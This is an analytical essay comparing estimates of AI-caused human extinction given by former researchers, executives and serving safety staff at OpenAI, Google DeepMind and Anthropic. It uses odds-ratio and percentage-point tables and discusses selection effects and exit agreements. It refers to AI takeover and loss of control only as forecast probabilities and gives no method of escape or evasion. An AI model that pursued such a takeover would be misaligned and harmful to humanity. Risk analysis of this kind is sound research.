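| If "not zero" means | Gap with Turner, points | Odds ratio with Turner | Gap with Irving, points | Odds ratio with Irving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33 | 500 | 50 | 999 |
| 1% | 32 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 5% | 28 | 9.5 | 45 | 19 |
| 10% | 23 | 4.5 | 40 | 9 |
| 20% | 13 | 2 | 30 | 4 |
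| 50% | −17 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The last row looks odd, but it is consistent with "not zero". Her other remarks narrow the possibilities only a little. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that she reaffirmed the 2023 statement's view that the danger deserves the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics. That would be a strange thing to say about a risk of one in a billion, but not about a risk of 0.1 percent or 20 percent.

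Choosing 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent cuts the odds ratio with Turner to a tenth but barely changes the gap in percentage points. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care more about the gap in points, since expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. The odds ratio is more useful for comparing how differently two people read the evidence.

The former researchers' figures are also uncertain. If Turner's 25 percent from the summer refers to the same event, using it would lower the odds ratio at the 5 percent reading from 9.5 to 6.3. His one in three may also assume that AI development stays on its present course. If there is an 80 percent chance that it does, and a changed course would be safe, his overall figure would be about 27 percent and the odds ratio 6.9.

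Irving's 50 percent is even less firm. He had earlier put the risk at 10 to 90 percent because he felt unable to be more precise, and later decided that the honest thing was to give the middle, according to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report that relays an article in the British *Express*. He expects his figure to stay in that range until humanity either survives or doesn't. Measured against a 5 percent reading of "not zero", his 50 percent gives the odds ratio of 19 in the table, but the ends of his range give about 2 and 171.

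The Google comparison supports only a weak conclusion, because Ibrahim's published words are compatible with both a large disagreement with the two former researchers and none at all. The disagreement is large if she privately thinks extinction is 5 percent likely or less.

### Irving and Christiano beside Legg

Legg is the only member of Google DeepMind's leadership in the comparison who has put percentages on extinction, and his figures, 5 and 50 percent, overlap with those of the former staff. Irving's estimate of 50 percent equals Legg's upper figure and is 45 percentage points above his lower one. Measured as odds, Irving's estimate is 19 times Legg's lower figure.

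Christiano's 2023 figure for most people dying, 20 percent, falls between Legg's two numbers, 5 and 50 percent. It is 15 points above the lower number, and the odds it implies are 4.75 times as high. It is 30 points below the upper number, which implies odds four times as high as Christiano's. So Legg, a serving DeepMind leader, might have been either more or less worried than Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher.

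Christiano's outcome is slightly broader than Legg's, because "most people" can mean anything over half. The difference may be small, since *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces a breakdown in which he labels the same 9 percentage points "most humans die" in one place and "additional extinction probability" in another. His 46 percent for an irreversibly ruined future would be a worse match. Using it would raise the odds ratio with Legg's lower number from 4.75 to about 16, even though Christiano gave both probabilities in the same post.

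His podcast answer, "up to a 50-50 chance of doom", covers a period closer to Legg's one year. But "up to" makes that number an upper limit, and "doom" does not clearly mean extinction.

Legg was also asked to assume that people build the AI badly. If there were an even chance of that, and well-built AI were safe, his two estimates would halve to 2.5 and 25 percent. Irving's odds would then be 3 to 39 times Legg's, and their estimates would no longer overlap. Christiano's 20 percent would still fall within Legg's lowered range.

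The difference in dates is a bigger problem than any of these. Legg answered in 2011, twelve years before Christiano's post and fifteen before Irving's essay, when DeepMind was a new company and no chatbot could hold a conversation about physics. Two people who agreed about the evidence then could be far apart by 2026. The overlap doesn't show what Legg thinks now, but it is evidence against the idea that anyone who runs an AI company must have thought extinction a remote possibility.

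### Kokotajlo beside Altman

Kokotajlo and Altman both spoke in July 2026. Kokotajlo may have recorded his interview before the news about Hugging Face. Either way, the news is unlikely to explain his figure, because he had already given 70 percent in 2024. Neither man set a deadline, so the comparison needs adjusting for the outcome and the condition but not for the time horizon.

Altman was asked about AI wiping out humanity, while Kokotajlo's 70 percent probably covers a broader set of catastrophes. Altman has also warned of losing control to AI, on the podcast *Figuring Out*, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. He gave no probability for that, though, so the two estimates can be matched only by narrowing Kokotajlo's to human extinction.

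In Christiano's 2023 figures, most people die in about 43 percent of ruined futures. Applying that share to Kokotajlo's 70 percent gives a 30 percent chance that most people, though not necessarily everyone, would die. The ratio is Christiano's, however, and Kokotajlo may think extinction makes up a much larger part of the danger.

His figure also assumes that the present course continues. If we again use an illustrative 80 percent chance that it does, and assume no risk on a safer course, 30 percent becomes 24 percent. The table shows the gap at each step, with "very low" counted as 5 percent.

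| Step | Kokotajlo's figure | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 70% | 65 | 44 |
| Outcome narrowed to most people dying | 30% | 25 | 8.1 |
| Allowing for a change of course | 24% | 19 | 6.0 |

Most of the reduction comes from matching the outcome, which removes 40 of the original 65 points and divides the odds ratio by more than five. Allowing for a change of course removes another 6 points and divides the ratio by about 1.4. The remaining gap is 19 points, roughly 70 percent smaller than the original.

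The choice of measure matters more if Altman meant 1 percent. The same adjustments then remove 46 of the 69 points, two-thirds of the raw gap, and reduce the odds ratio from 231 to 31. That remaining difference in odds is larger than the one between 5 and 50 percent, although the drop in points might suggest that most of the disagreement came from wording.

Kokotajlo's converted estimate of 24 percent is also close to Turner's, which is 27 percent after the same allowance for a change of course. Their original estimates were 37 percentage points apart. Former OpenAI staff may therefore seem more alarmed than former Google DeepMind staff largely because Kokotajlo's estimate covers a broader outcome, although this depends on the borrowed 43 percent figure.

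Kokotajlo's figure changes with the ratio used. Extinction makes up at least three-quarters of the total in Buterin's figures, which would put Kokotajlo at about 53 percent with no allowance for a change of course. It makes up one-sixth in the figures from the commenter under Christiano's post, which would put Kokotajlo at about 9 percent with the allowance. The next table combines these cases with different readings of Altman's phrase. Each cell shows the odds ratio, followed by the gap in percentage points in brackets.

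| If "very low" means | Kokotajlo at 9% | Kokotajlo at 24% | Kokotajlo at 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 (8) | 31 (23) | 110 (52) |
| 5% | 2.0 (4) | 6.0 (19) | 21 (48) |
| 10% | 0.9 (−1) | 2.8 (14) | 9.9 (43) |
| 20% | 0.4 (−11) | 1.3 (4) | 4.4 (33) |

The negative entries are the least plausible, because they are correct only if Kokotajlo thinks humanity would survive most catastrophes and Altman calls a risk of 10 percent or more "very low". A value below 1 percent for Altman is much more plausible, and it would raise every odds ratio in the top row while adding at most one percentage point to the gaps.

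The table also shows that the two measures can rank gaps differently. With Kokotajlo at 24 percent and Altman at 1 percent, the gap is 23 points and the odds ratio is 31. With Kokotajlo at 53 percent and Altman at 20 percent, the gap is wider, at 33 points, but the odds ratio is 4.4.

The "10 or eight or six" that Altman mentioned to *Fortune* in September is a poor substitute for these readings. The 10 came from the interviewer's question, and Prothom Alo reports that Altman did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. The question also had a deadline, the end of the decade, while his July answer had none. Against Kokotajlo's 24 percent, the three numbers would give odds ratios of about 2.8, 3.6 and 4.9, a fairly small gap.

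Altman also said in the interview that nobody should take a 10 percent risk of destroying humanity by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI had not taken one and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Taken at face value, this puts the risk from OpenAI's own conduct below 10 percent for that period. His July answer covered the risk from every AI company with no end date, which could be higher. His assurance that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is not an existential threat covers only that system.

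Amodei belongs in neither column, but his estimate is a partial check because he is a chief executive who gives numbers. Shontell puts Amodei's p(doom) at 10 to 25 percent. If most people die in 43 percent of the futures he has in mind, that becomes about 4 to 11 percent, and Altman's "very low" could easily fall in that range. At least one former OpenAI researcher may therefore be close to Altman on extinction, even though "25 percent" and "very low" would look far apart in a headline.

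### Christiano as former staff, as leadership, and left out

Christiano belongs to both groups in the OpenAI comparison because he is a former employee who is now a director. He published the 4 and 15 percent estimates on the day he joined the board, so he must have formed those views while outside the company. In the same statement, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

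Comparing his figures with Altman's requires converting a three-year risk to a ten-year one, and a risk of losing control to a risk of most people dying. At a constant yearly rate, 15 percent over three years becomes about 42 percent over ten. In 2023 he thought most people would die within ten years of powerful AI in half of the takeovers he foresaw, which makes the risk of most people dying about 21 percent. If nearly all the danger falls in the next three years, the ten-year risk of losing control stays near 15 percent, and the risk of most people dying is about 7.5 percent. His one-year figure of 4 percent does little to show which estimate is closer. A constant rate would put 5 percent in the first year, so he expects the yearly risk to rise a little at first, but it could fall steeply after that.

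The table uses 21 percent for Christiano and 24 percent for Kokotajlo. Where Christiano and someone else are on the same side of a comparison, it uses the geometric mean of their odds. The figures in brackets are percentage points.

| How Christiano counts | "Very low" means 1% | "Very low" means 5% | "Very low" means 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 31 (23) | 6.0 (19) | 1.3 (4) |
| Former staff, with Kokotajlo | 29 (21) | 5.5 (17) | 1.2 (2) |
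| Leadership, with Altman | 6.1 (19) | 2.7 (13) | 1.2 (4) |

Counting Christiano as former staff barely changes the odds ratio, because on these assumptions he and Kokotajlo are only three percentage points apart. Counting him as leadership cuts the ratio by more than half if "very low" means 5 percent, and by a factor of five if it means 1 percent. But a disagreement inside the company is then harder to see. At the 5 percent reading, Christiano's odds are about five times Altman's, nearly as high a multiple as Kokotajlo's.

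If Christiano's estimate is 7.5 percent instead of 21, the effect reverses. At the 5 percent reading, the odds ratio is 3.0 with Christiano among the former staff and 4.8 with him in the leadership, because his estimate is closer to Altman's than to Kokotajlo's. Any argument that uses him to show that OpenAI's leadership is more worried, or that its former staff are less worried, depends on an assumption about what happens after 2029.

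It is fairest to leave Christiano out of the main result, because he is a director, not an executive. He also says that his joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Averaging his number with a guess at Altman's would produce a figure that represents neither man's opinion.

Christiano is still useful for one comparison because he holds a position of authority and states numbers. At a constant rate, Turner's one in three over ten years is about 11 percent over three. Halving Christiano's 15 percent, to count only takeovers in which most people die, gives 7.5 percent. The gap between the former Google DeepMind researcher and the OpenAI director, who spoke six weeks apart, is small, at 4 percentage points and an odds ratio of 1.6. Irving and Kokotajlo also gave numbers in 2026, but neither set a deadline, so their numbers can't be converted to three years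 in the same way. Christiano, like Turner, spent years as a safety researcher, so their agreement may have little to do with his current position.

His November remarks would change these figures again. He described the one-year risk as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which, taken as 10 percent, gives odds 2.7 times those in his September footnote. His answer changed over those two months by about as much as the OpenAI comparison changes, at the 5 percent reading, when he is moved from one group to the other.

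### How low the executives' figures would have to be

Christiano's answers can vary by an odds ratio of about 4 from one day to the next. If only a larger gap counts as a real difference, an executive's private estimate must have odds less than about a quarter of Christiano's.

| Former researcher's figure | Gap exceeds an odds ratio of 4 if the executive means less than |
|---|---|
| Irving, 50% | 20% |
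| Turner, one in three | 11% |
| Kokotajlo, converted to 24% | 7% |
| Kokotajlo, converted to 9% | 2.5% |

Most people would probably take "very low" to mean less than 7 percent when talking about everyone dying, so it seems more likely than not that there is a real gap between Kokotajlo and Altman. That gap is much smaller than the one between 70 percent and nearly zero. The case for a gap between Kokotajlo and Ibrahim is weaker, because "not zero" does not suggest that she thinks the number is small.

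The odds ratio depends more on how the executives' wording is read than on any other assumption in these calculations. Reading "very low" as 1 percent instead of 20 multiplies the ratio by 25. Raising the share of Kokotajlo's catastrophe probability assigned to extinction from one-sixth to three-quarters multiplies it by about 8, and the allowance for a change of course alters it by less than half. It would therefore help more to know whether Altman meant more or less than 1 percent than to refine the former researchers' figures.

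## Where serving safety staff stand

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI was at least 10 percent. His is the only extinction figure in this comparison given that year by a safety researcher still working at either company. That minimum is lower than Turner's one in three and higher than many readings of Altman's "very low". Whether Nanda is closer to the researchers who left or to the executives depends on how far above 10 percent his own estimate is and on how one measures the distance.

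The other evidence from serving staff is older or vaguer, and consists mainly of a few remarks from 2023 and a small survey from 2021.

### Neel Nanda and the Palisade interviews

Nanda gave his figure in a video for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them. Palisade interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and shared the recordings with Reuters. The Jerusalem Post ran the Reuters report on 29 September as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. It gives Nanda's view as at least a 10 percent chance that AI "could lead to" human extinction. Taken literally, that might be only the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. But Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, which translates his words into Italian, gives at least a 10 percent chance that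 AI causes extinction, so he probably meant the chance of extinction itself. In both accounts, he calls the number ridiculously high.

Ibrahim's "not zero" closely matches Nanda's figure. Both work at Google DeepMind, both were talking about extinction, neither account includes a deadline or a condition, and the press reported their remarks less than eight weeks apart. But both statements give only a lower bound, so they can't show which speaker is more worried. Both would be true if, for example, Ibrahim privately thought the probability was 15 percent and Nanda thought it was 10.

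Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risks, according to SMARTmania. His decision to stay therefore does not mean that he finds the danger acceptable. He presumably expects safety research to do some good, so his "at least 10 percent" may already allow for its benefits, in which case his estimate without that research would be higher.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, also appears in the videos. He said the leading companies should be taking very careful steps but were racing each other "kind of blindfolded", and that it is "anybody's guess" whether the result will be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job, or "maybe all dead". Listing three outcomes does not imply that each has a one-third chance. His remark is closer to Ibrahim's refusal to guess than to Nanda's estimate, although he was far more critical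 of how the companies behave.

Asked whether talk of extinction is just marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said that people should certainly distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her, Punto Informatico reports. It is not obvious whether her salary would lead her to overstate or understate the risk. A company may gain if people think its technology is enormously powerful, but it may also lose customers and political support if its own researchers expect a disaster.

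The videos are poor evidence of what safety staff think on average. According to SMARTmania's summary of Palisade's answers to common questions, Palisade found people through its contacts, and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent would have had less reason to sit for an interview. Members of safety teams are also overrepresented, but that doesn't matter for a study of safety researchers. Palisade had filmed 22 people and published 12 interviews. Some of the 12, including Irving and Kokotajlo, had already left the companies.

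Some safety researchers are more hopeful. Rohin Shah's argument about short training tasks, which Irving rejected, implies a lower risk than Irving's 50 percent but doesn't give a specific figure.

A job in safety also doesn't always mean working on extinction. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes David Robinson, the former lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, as not that worried about existential risk. Robinson was concerned about more ordinary failures. A poll of everyone with "safety" in their job title might therefore produce a lower figure than Nanda's.

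### Three figures from 2023

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reproduces three 2023 estimates from people then working at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The best known is Jan Leike's range of 10 to 90 percent, given while he co-led OpenAI's alignment work.

Leike's range came from his interviewer, who said that he had not spent much time pinning down his own p(doom) but guessed that it was more than 10 percent and less than 90. Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too." Unlike Pichai, who never adopted his interviewer's 10 percent, Leike accepted the range as his own. But he might also have accepted 5 to 80 percent if the interviewer had suggested it.

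Leike's range is wide, with odds at the top 81 times those at the bottom. It is compatible with Christiano's 46 percent for a ruined future, Turner's one in three and Kokotajlo's 70 percent, so it doesn't show whose estimate was closest to his. The bottom of the range is more informative. Leike was willing to say publicly, while he was one of the heads of safety work at OpenAI, that the chance of doom was probably not in single digits. He and the interviewer did not define "doom" in the exchange, so he may still have put extinction below 10 percent.

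Kokotajlo was already giving a 70 percent estimate while he worked at OpenAI. The supplement quotes him as saying in 2023 that "AI doom is 70% likely", and that people who put it below about 20 percent were being very unreasonable. That counts as a staff figure, while his figures from 2024 and 2026 are a former employee's.

Kokotajlo was a governance researcher, so he only marginally counts as safety staff, and he defined "doom" no more clearly than Leike did. But he gave a very high number while still employed, so such numbers don't come only from people who have left. His estimate also shows how far apart staff at the same company could be. A colleague who put the risk at 15 percent would have been more worried than most of the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey that year, yet Kokotajlo would have called that estimate very unreasonable.

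An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. She replied, "Off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something."

Her answer might be higher than her probability of extinction, because she could die in an AI disaster that most people survive, or lower, because she could die of something else decades before AI kills everyone. The first effect would matter more if she expected the danger soon, and she said that 2100 was very far away given how quickly the technology was developing.

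A 20 percent risk between 2023 and 2100 works out to about 3 percent over ten years if the yearly rate is constant, or close to 20 percent if nearly all the danger falls in the first decade. Turner's one in three is higher than both figures, though he spoke three years later and after the attack on Hugging Face.

All three figures come from a supplement meant to show that concern about an AI disaster is widespread, and everyone it quotes signed the 2023 statement. A Google DeepMind researcher who thought extinction was a remote possibility would have been unlikely to appear in it.

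The supplement also criticizes the use of single probabilities. People may give a high number because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe, or because they think people could prevent one but won't. This distinction is useful for judging serving staff, since a researcher who stays to reduce the risk, as Nanda does, must think somebody can reduce it. Two people could both give his estimate of 10 percent and still disagree about whether the job is worth doing.

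### The 2021 survey of people working on AI risk

In May 2021, a staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, asked people who worked on long-term AI risk for two probabilities. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the survey on to colleagues who did such work at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

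About 117 people received the survey and 44 (38 percent) answered. The survey's two questions each named a different cause and asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result.

| Cause | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | About 30% | 20% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | About 40% | 30% |

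The organizer later published a breakdown by employer for the second question.

| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | About 21% | 26% |
| Any named employer except MIRI | About 28% | 26% |
| None given | About 45% | 35% |

The OpenAI respondents were much less pessimistic than MIRI's and slightly less pessimistic than the others who named an employer. Nobody named DeepMind, though some of its researchers may be among the respondents who left the employer question blank, so the survey can't show what DeepMind's safety staff thought. The OpenAI figures come from very few people, because only 22 respondents named an employer other than MIRI, and OpenAI was one of four such employers.

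The organizer had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university centers would give a probability above 10 percent on a question similar to the survey's first. Among respondents who named one of those employers, only 11 of 19 (58 percent) did, even though the outcome was far broader than extinction.

Some respondents were not sure what the outcome meant. One pointed out that a future much better than the present could still be drastically worse than the best one possible. Another answered 50 percent to the second question but said the answer would be more like 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading.

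Converting the OpenAI median to a probability of extinction therefore involves a lot of guesswork. The three ratios used to convert Kokotajlo's figure would turn 26 percent into about 4, 11 or 20 percent. That range includes Nanda's 10 percent, but the survey dates from 2021, five years before his statement. At the time of the survey, ChatGPT had not been released, and most of the systems that worry today's researchers did not exist.

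A second survey at about the same time shows how much such results depend on whom the organizers invite and how they ask. It had 75 respondents and defined AI catastrophe more broadly, to include misuse. Although a broader definition would normally raise the answers, the mean was 23 percent and the median 10. The organizers did not invite anyone from OpenAI or DeepMind, and only one respondent named MIRI. They also offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

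More recent evidence about company staff as a group comes from an open letter. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed it in July 2026, asking the US government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. As with the 2023 statement, a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks a catastrophe is, and a signer might have been thinking mainly of jobs or cyberattacks.

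### Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff are outside the comparison but provide a check on it, because two of the company's senior safety researchers spoke plainly about extinction while employed there. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, agreeing that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes him putting the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Scripps News gives his figure as under 10 percent, which reverses his meaning.

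Financial Express stresses that this was Hubinger's personal view and not a forecast by Anthropic. He thought the risk from present models was low. He worried that AI systems would help build better ones until superintelligence arrived, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning it and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's statement matches Turner's better than Nanda's does. Hubinger and Turner were both talking about everyone dying within ten years, and they spoke about six weeks apart. If Hubinger meant exactly 10 percent, the odds ratio between their estimates would be 4.5, slightly more than the day-to-day variation that Christiano reported in his own answers. If he meant more than about 11 percent, the ratio would be below 4. Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at his company, may therefore disagree very little with Turner, who left a different one.

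Resignations with warnings were not new by then. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's was different because important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed his view.

Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. He wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

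If the same were true at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, it would count against a simple divide between worried researchers and relaxed managers. Executives would be among the most worried people at their companies, and their mild public wording would be a poor guide to their beliefs. Coxon made a similar claim, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He named nobody, though, and gave no probabilities.

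Some senior figures at OpenAI have shown signs of concern. Financial Express reports that Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in an essay published two days before Coxon's post that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling AI at full speed indefinitely. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had said only days earlier that AI was speeding into a frightening and uncontrollable phase. That wording is the journalists' paraphrase, and it includes no probability.

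Marks's remark is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind than about his own company. He wrote of "AI developers" in general, but he presumably knows Anthropic's staff best, and Anthropic may be unusual. thezvi reports that talking to its technical staff can be very different from talking to those at other laboratories, with a much greater sense of understanding and responsibility. Coxon's comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI suggests the same.

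The remark is also ambiguous. "Senior" might mean experienced researchers, which would exclude executives who came from business or product teams. "Concerned" might describe how much people worry about the danger rather than how likely they think it is. A manager who shares a junior colleague's 10 percent estimate may well worry more, because the manager has to decide what the company does next.

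The few numbers from Anthropic neither support nor contradict Marks. Amodei, the chief executive, gives 10 to 25 percent for things going very badly, while Hubinger, a safety researcher, gives "greater than 10 percent" for extinction within a decade. Converted to a probability of extinction, Amodei's range came to about 4 to 11 percent, which would make him less worried than Hubinger. A higher ratio of extinction to other disasters could reverse that order.

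### The distance to leavers and to executives

The table lists the staff statements, with Hubinger's included for comparison.

| Date | Speaker and job that day | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Probability or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | OpenAI respondents to the survey | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers wanted | None | None | Median 26% |
| 2023 | Leike, co-lead of OpenAI's alignment work | "P(doom)" | None | None | More than 10%, less than 90%; the interviewer's range |
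| 2023 | Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | "AI doom" | None | None | 70% |
| 2023 | Krakovna, research scientist at Google DeepMind | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | None | "Like 20 percent or something" |
| 8 September 2026 | Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic; outside check | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | More than 10% |
| Reported 29 September 2026 | Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind | Extinction | None | None | At least 10% |
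| Reported 29 September 2026 | Cerón Uribe, alignment research engineer at OpenAI | "Maybe all dead" | None | None | "Anybody's guess" |

If Nanda meant exactly 10 percent, Turner's estimate of one in three is about 23 percentage points higher than his. An executive who privately puts extinction anywhere between 0 and 10 percent is at most 10 points lower. Nanda's estimate would therefore be closer, in percentage points, to any such executive's than to Turner's.

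Comparing odds can give the opposite answer. Nanda's 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9 and Turner's one in three is odds of 1 to 2, so Turner's odds are 4.5 times Nanda's. Nanda's odds are also 4.5 times those of an executive whose probability is about 2.4 percent. If the executive's figure is lower than that, Nanda is closer to Turner than to the executive.

An executive who thinks extinction is 1 percent likely would be only 9 percentage points below Nanda, but Nanda's odds would be 11 times as high. Nanda's estimate is much closer to Turner's than to the executive's when measured in odds, even though it is closer to the executive's in percentage points.

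But Nanda said "at least", so his actual estimate may be higher. The next table shows how high it would have to be to fall closer to Turner's than to an executive's. The executive figures are illustrative, and nobody at either company has given them.

| Executive's figure | Nearer to Turner in points if Nanda means more than | Nearer to Turner in odds if Nanda means more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17% | 2.2% |
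| 1% | 17% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 19% | 14% |
| 10% | 22% | 19% |
| 20% | 27% | 26% |

In the first two rows, the threshold in odds is below 10 percent, so Nanda is closer to Turner whatever he meant by "at least". In every other case, including all the comparisons in percentage points, the answer depends on Nanda's exact estimate, which he didn't give. If his estimate is 15 percent and the executive's is 5 percent, he is closer to the executive in percentage points but closer to Turner in odds. If his estimate is 25 percent, he is closer to Turner on both measures unless the executive's estimate is well above 10 percent.

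The threshold also depends on which former researcher is used. In odds, Nanda's 10 percent is closer to Turner's 25 percent from the summer than to an executive's estimate only if that estimate is below about 3.6 percent. With Irving's 50 percent, the executive's estimate would have to be below about 1.2 percent.

Irving's essay is the better match for Nanda in one respect, because neither of them set a deadline, while Turner's estimate covers only ten years. Turner's probability of extinction with no deadline must be at least one in three and could be considerably higher. If it were 50 percent, the 1.2 percent threshold would apply to him as well. Shortening Nanda's horizon to ten years instead would remove his floor, because someone who puts extinction at 10 percent over all time might put it at 3 percent over the next decade.

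Odds seem the better measure of whether serving researchers see the danger much as former ones do. By that measure, Nanda is probably closer to the former researchers than to Altman if Altman's "very low" means 1 percent or less, which is a natural use of the phrase when the outcome is everyone's death. If Altman meant 5 percent, Nanda could be closer to either. Ibrahim can't be placed in this way, because "not zero" could mean a figure higher than Nanda's.

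## Why former staff and executives give different figures

People who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe may be more likely to quit a company that builds it. If so, former staff would give higher figures than serving staff even if everyone spoke frankly and nobody changed their mind.

### Who leaves and who stays

In a hypothetical company of 100 researchers, 70 put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other 30 put it at 50 percent. Over a few years, 10 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second leave.

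| | Researchers at 10% | Researchers at 50% | Average figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 70 | 30 | 22% |
| Leavers | 7 | 12 | 35% |
| Stayers | 63 | 18 | 19% |

The average estimate among people who left is nearly twice the average among those who stayed, and the medians are even further apart, at 50 and 10 percent. Yet the average among those who stayed has fallen by only three points, because most of the company is still there. If both groups had left at the same rate, both averages would be 22 percent.

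Departures alone can't explain every gap. Everyone in the example believes the probability is at least 10 percent, so resignations couldn't bring the average among those who stay down to 1 percent. If an executive privately believes it is 1 percent, part of the explanation must be how people become executives. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster would presumably hesitate to run an AI company, and investors might hesitate to back them.

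OpenAI has lost enough safety researchers for such an effect to matter. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's count that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". But he had left four months earlier and could not speak for everyone's reasons, and his count did not cover the probabilities they gave for catastrophe. At least one of those who left, Leike, went to Anthropic, so he had not given up on working for a company that builds advanced AI.

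A high figure can also be a reason to stay, as it seems to be for Nanda. Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger at Anthropic, but only Coxon resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, attributes the difference to how they judged a familiar argument, that a careful company has to keep going because a less careful one would take its place. Coxon no longer thought this argument justified staying, while Hubinger apparently did.

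Distrust may be another reason the figures differ. Kokotajlo wrote in his farewell email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", NZ Herald reports. People who distrust a company probably give higher figures, since anyone who expects it to cut corners will expect worse results. The strength of this link is unknown, and the example's fourfold difference in how likely more worried researchers are to leave is only an assumption.

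### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

Serving staff might share former staff's views but keep quiet about them. If an alarming remark frightened investors or brought in regulators, a researcher whose savings are mostly company shares could lose a lot of money, and so could their colleagues. A chief executive who hopes to sell shares to the public has even more reason to be careful. IBTimes Australia reports that after Hubinger gave his figure, Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said she would plead with investors to avoid a company with such values.

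An executive who privately fears a catastrophe may have reasons other than money for not saying so. One commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and talk sense to them, even if that meant giving up their public voice. An executive might likewise decide that staying discreet and being present when decisions are made does more good than announcing a percentage.

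OpenAI's exit terms are the best-documented case of pressure on what people say. Until 2024, the company's standard paperwork for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to say negative things about OpenAI. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and told reporters that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to forfeit all of it.

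After the news site Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. The company promised to remove the clause and release former employees from it.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" open letter. They wrote that AI companies have a great deal of non-public information about the dangers of their systems and only weak obligations to share it with governments. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against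 employees who criticize them over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. All the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo.

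That is good evidence that some serving staff did not feel free to criticize their employer, but weaker evidence that they were hiding high probabilities of catastrophe, because a person can say that AI has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster without saying anything about OpenAI in particular. Christiano has confirmed that he signed the standard exit agreement, though he disputes one commenter's source on its legal and practical effect. He left OpenAI in 2021. In 2023, before the company released anyone from the clause, he published his estimates, including a 46 percent chance of an irreversibly ruined future.

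The clause applied to departing staff, so it would have directly quieted former staff, narrowing the public gap between them and the executives. It could restrain serving staff only indirectly, for example if they expected to leave one day and did not want a dispute over their shares.

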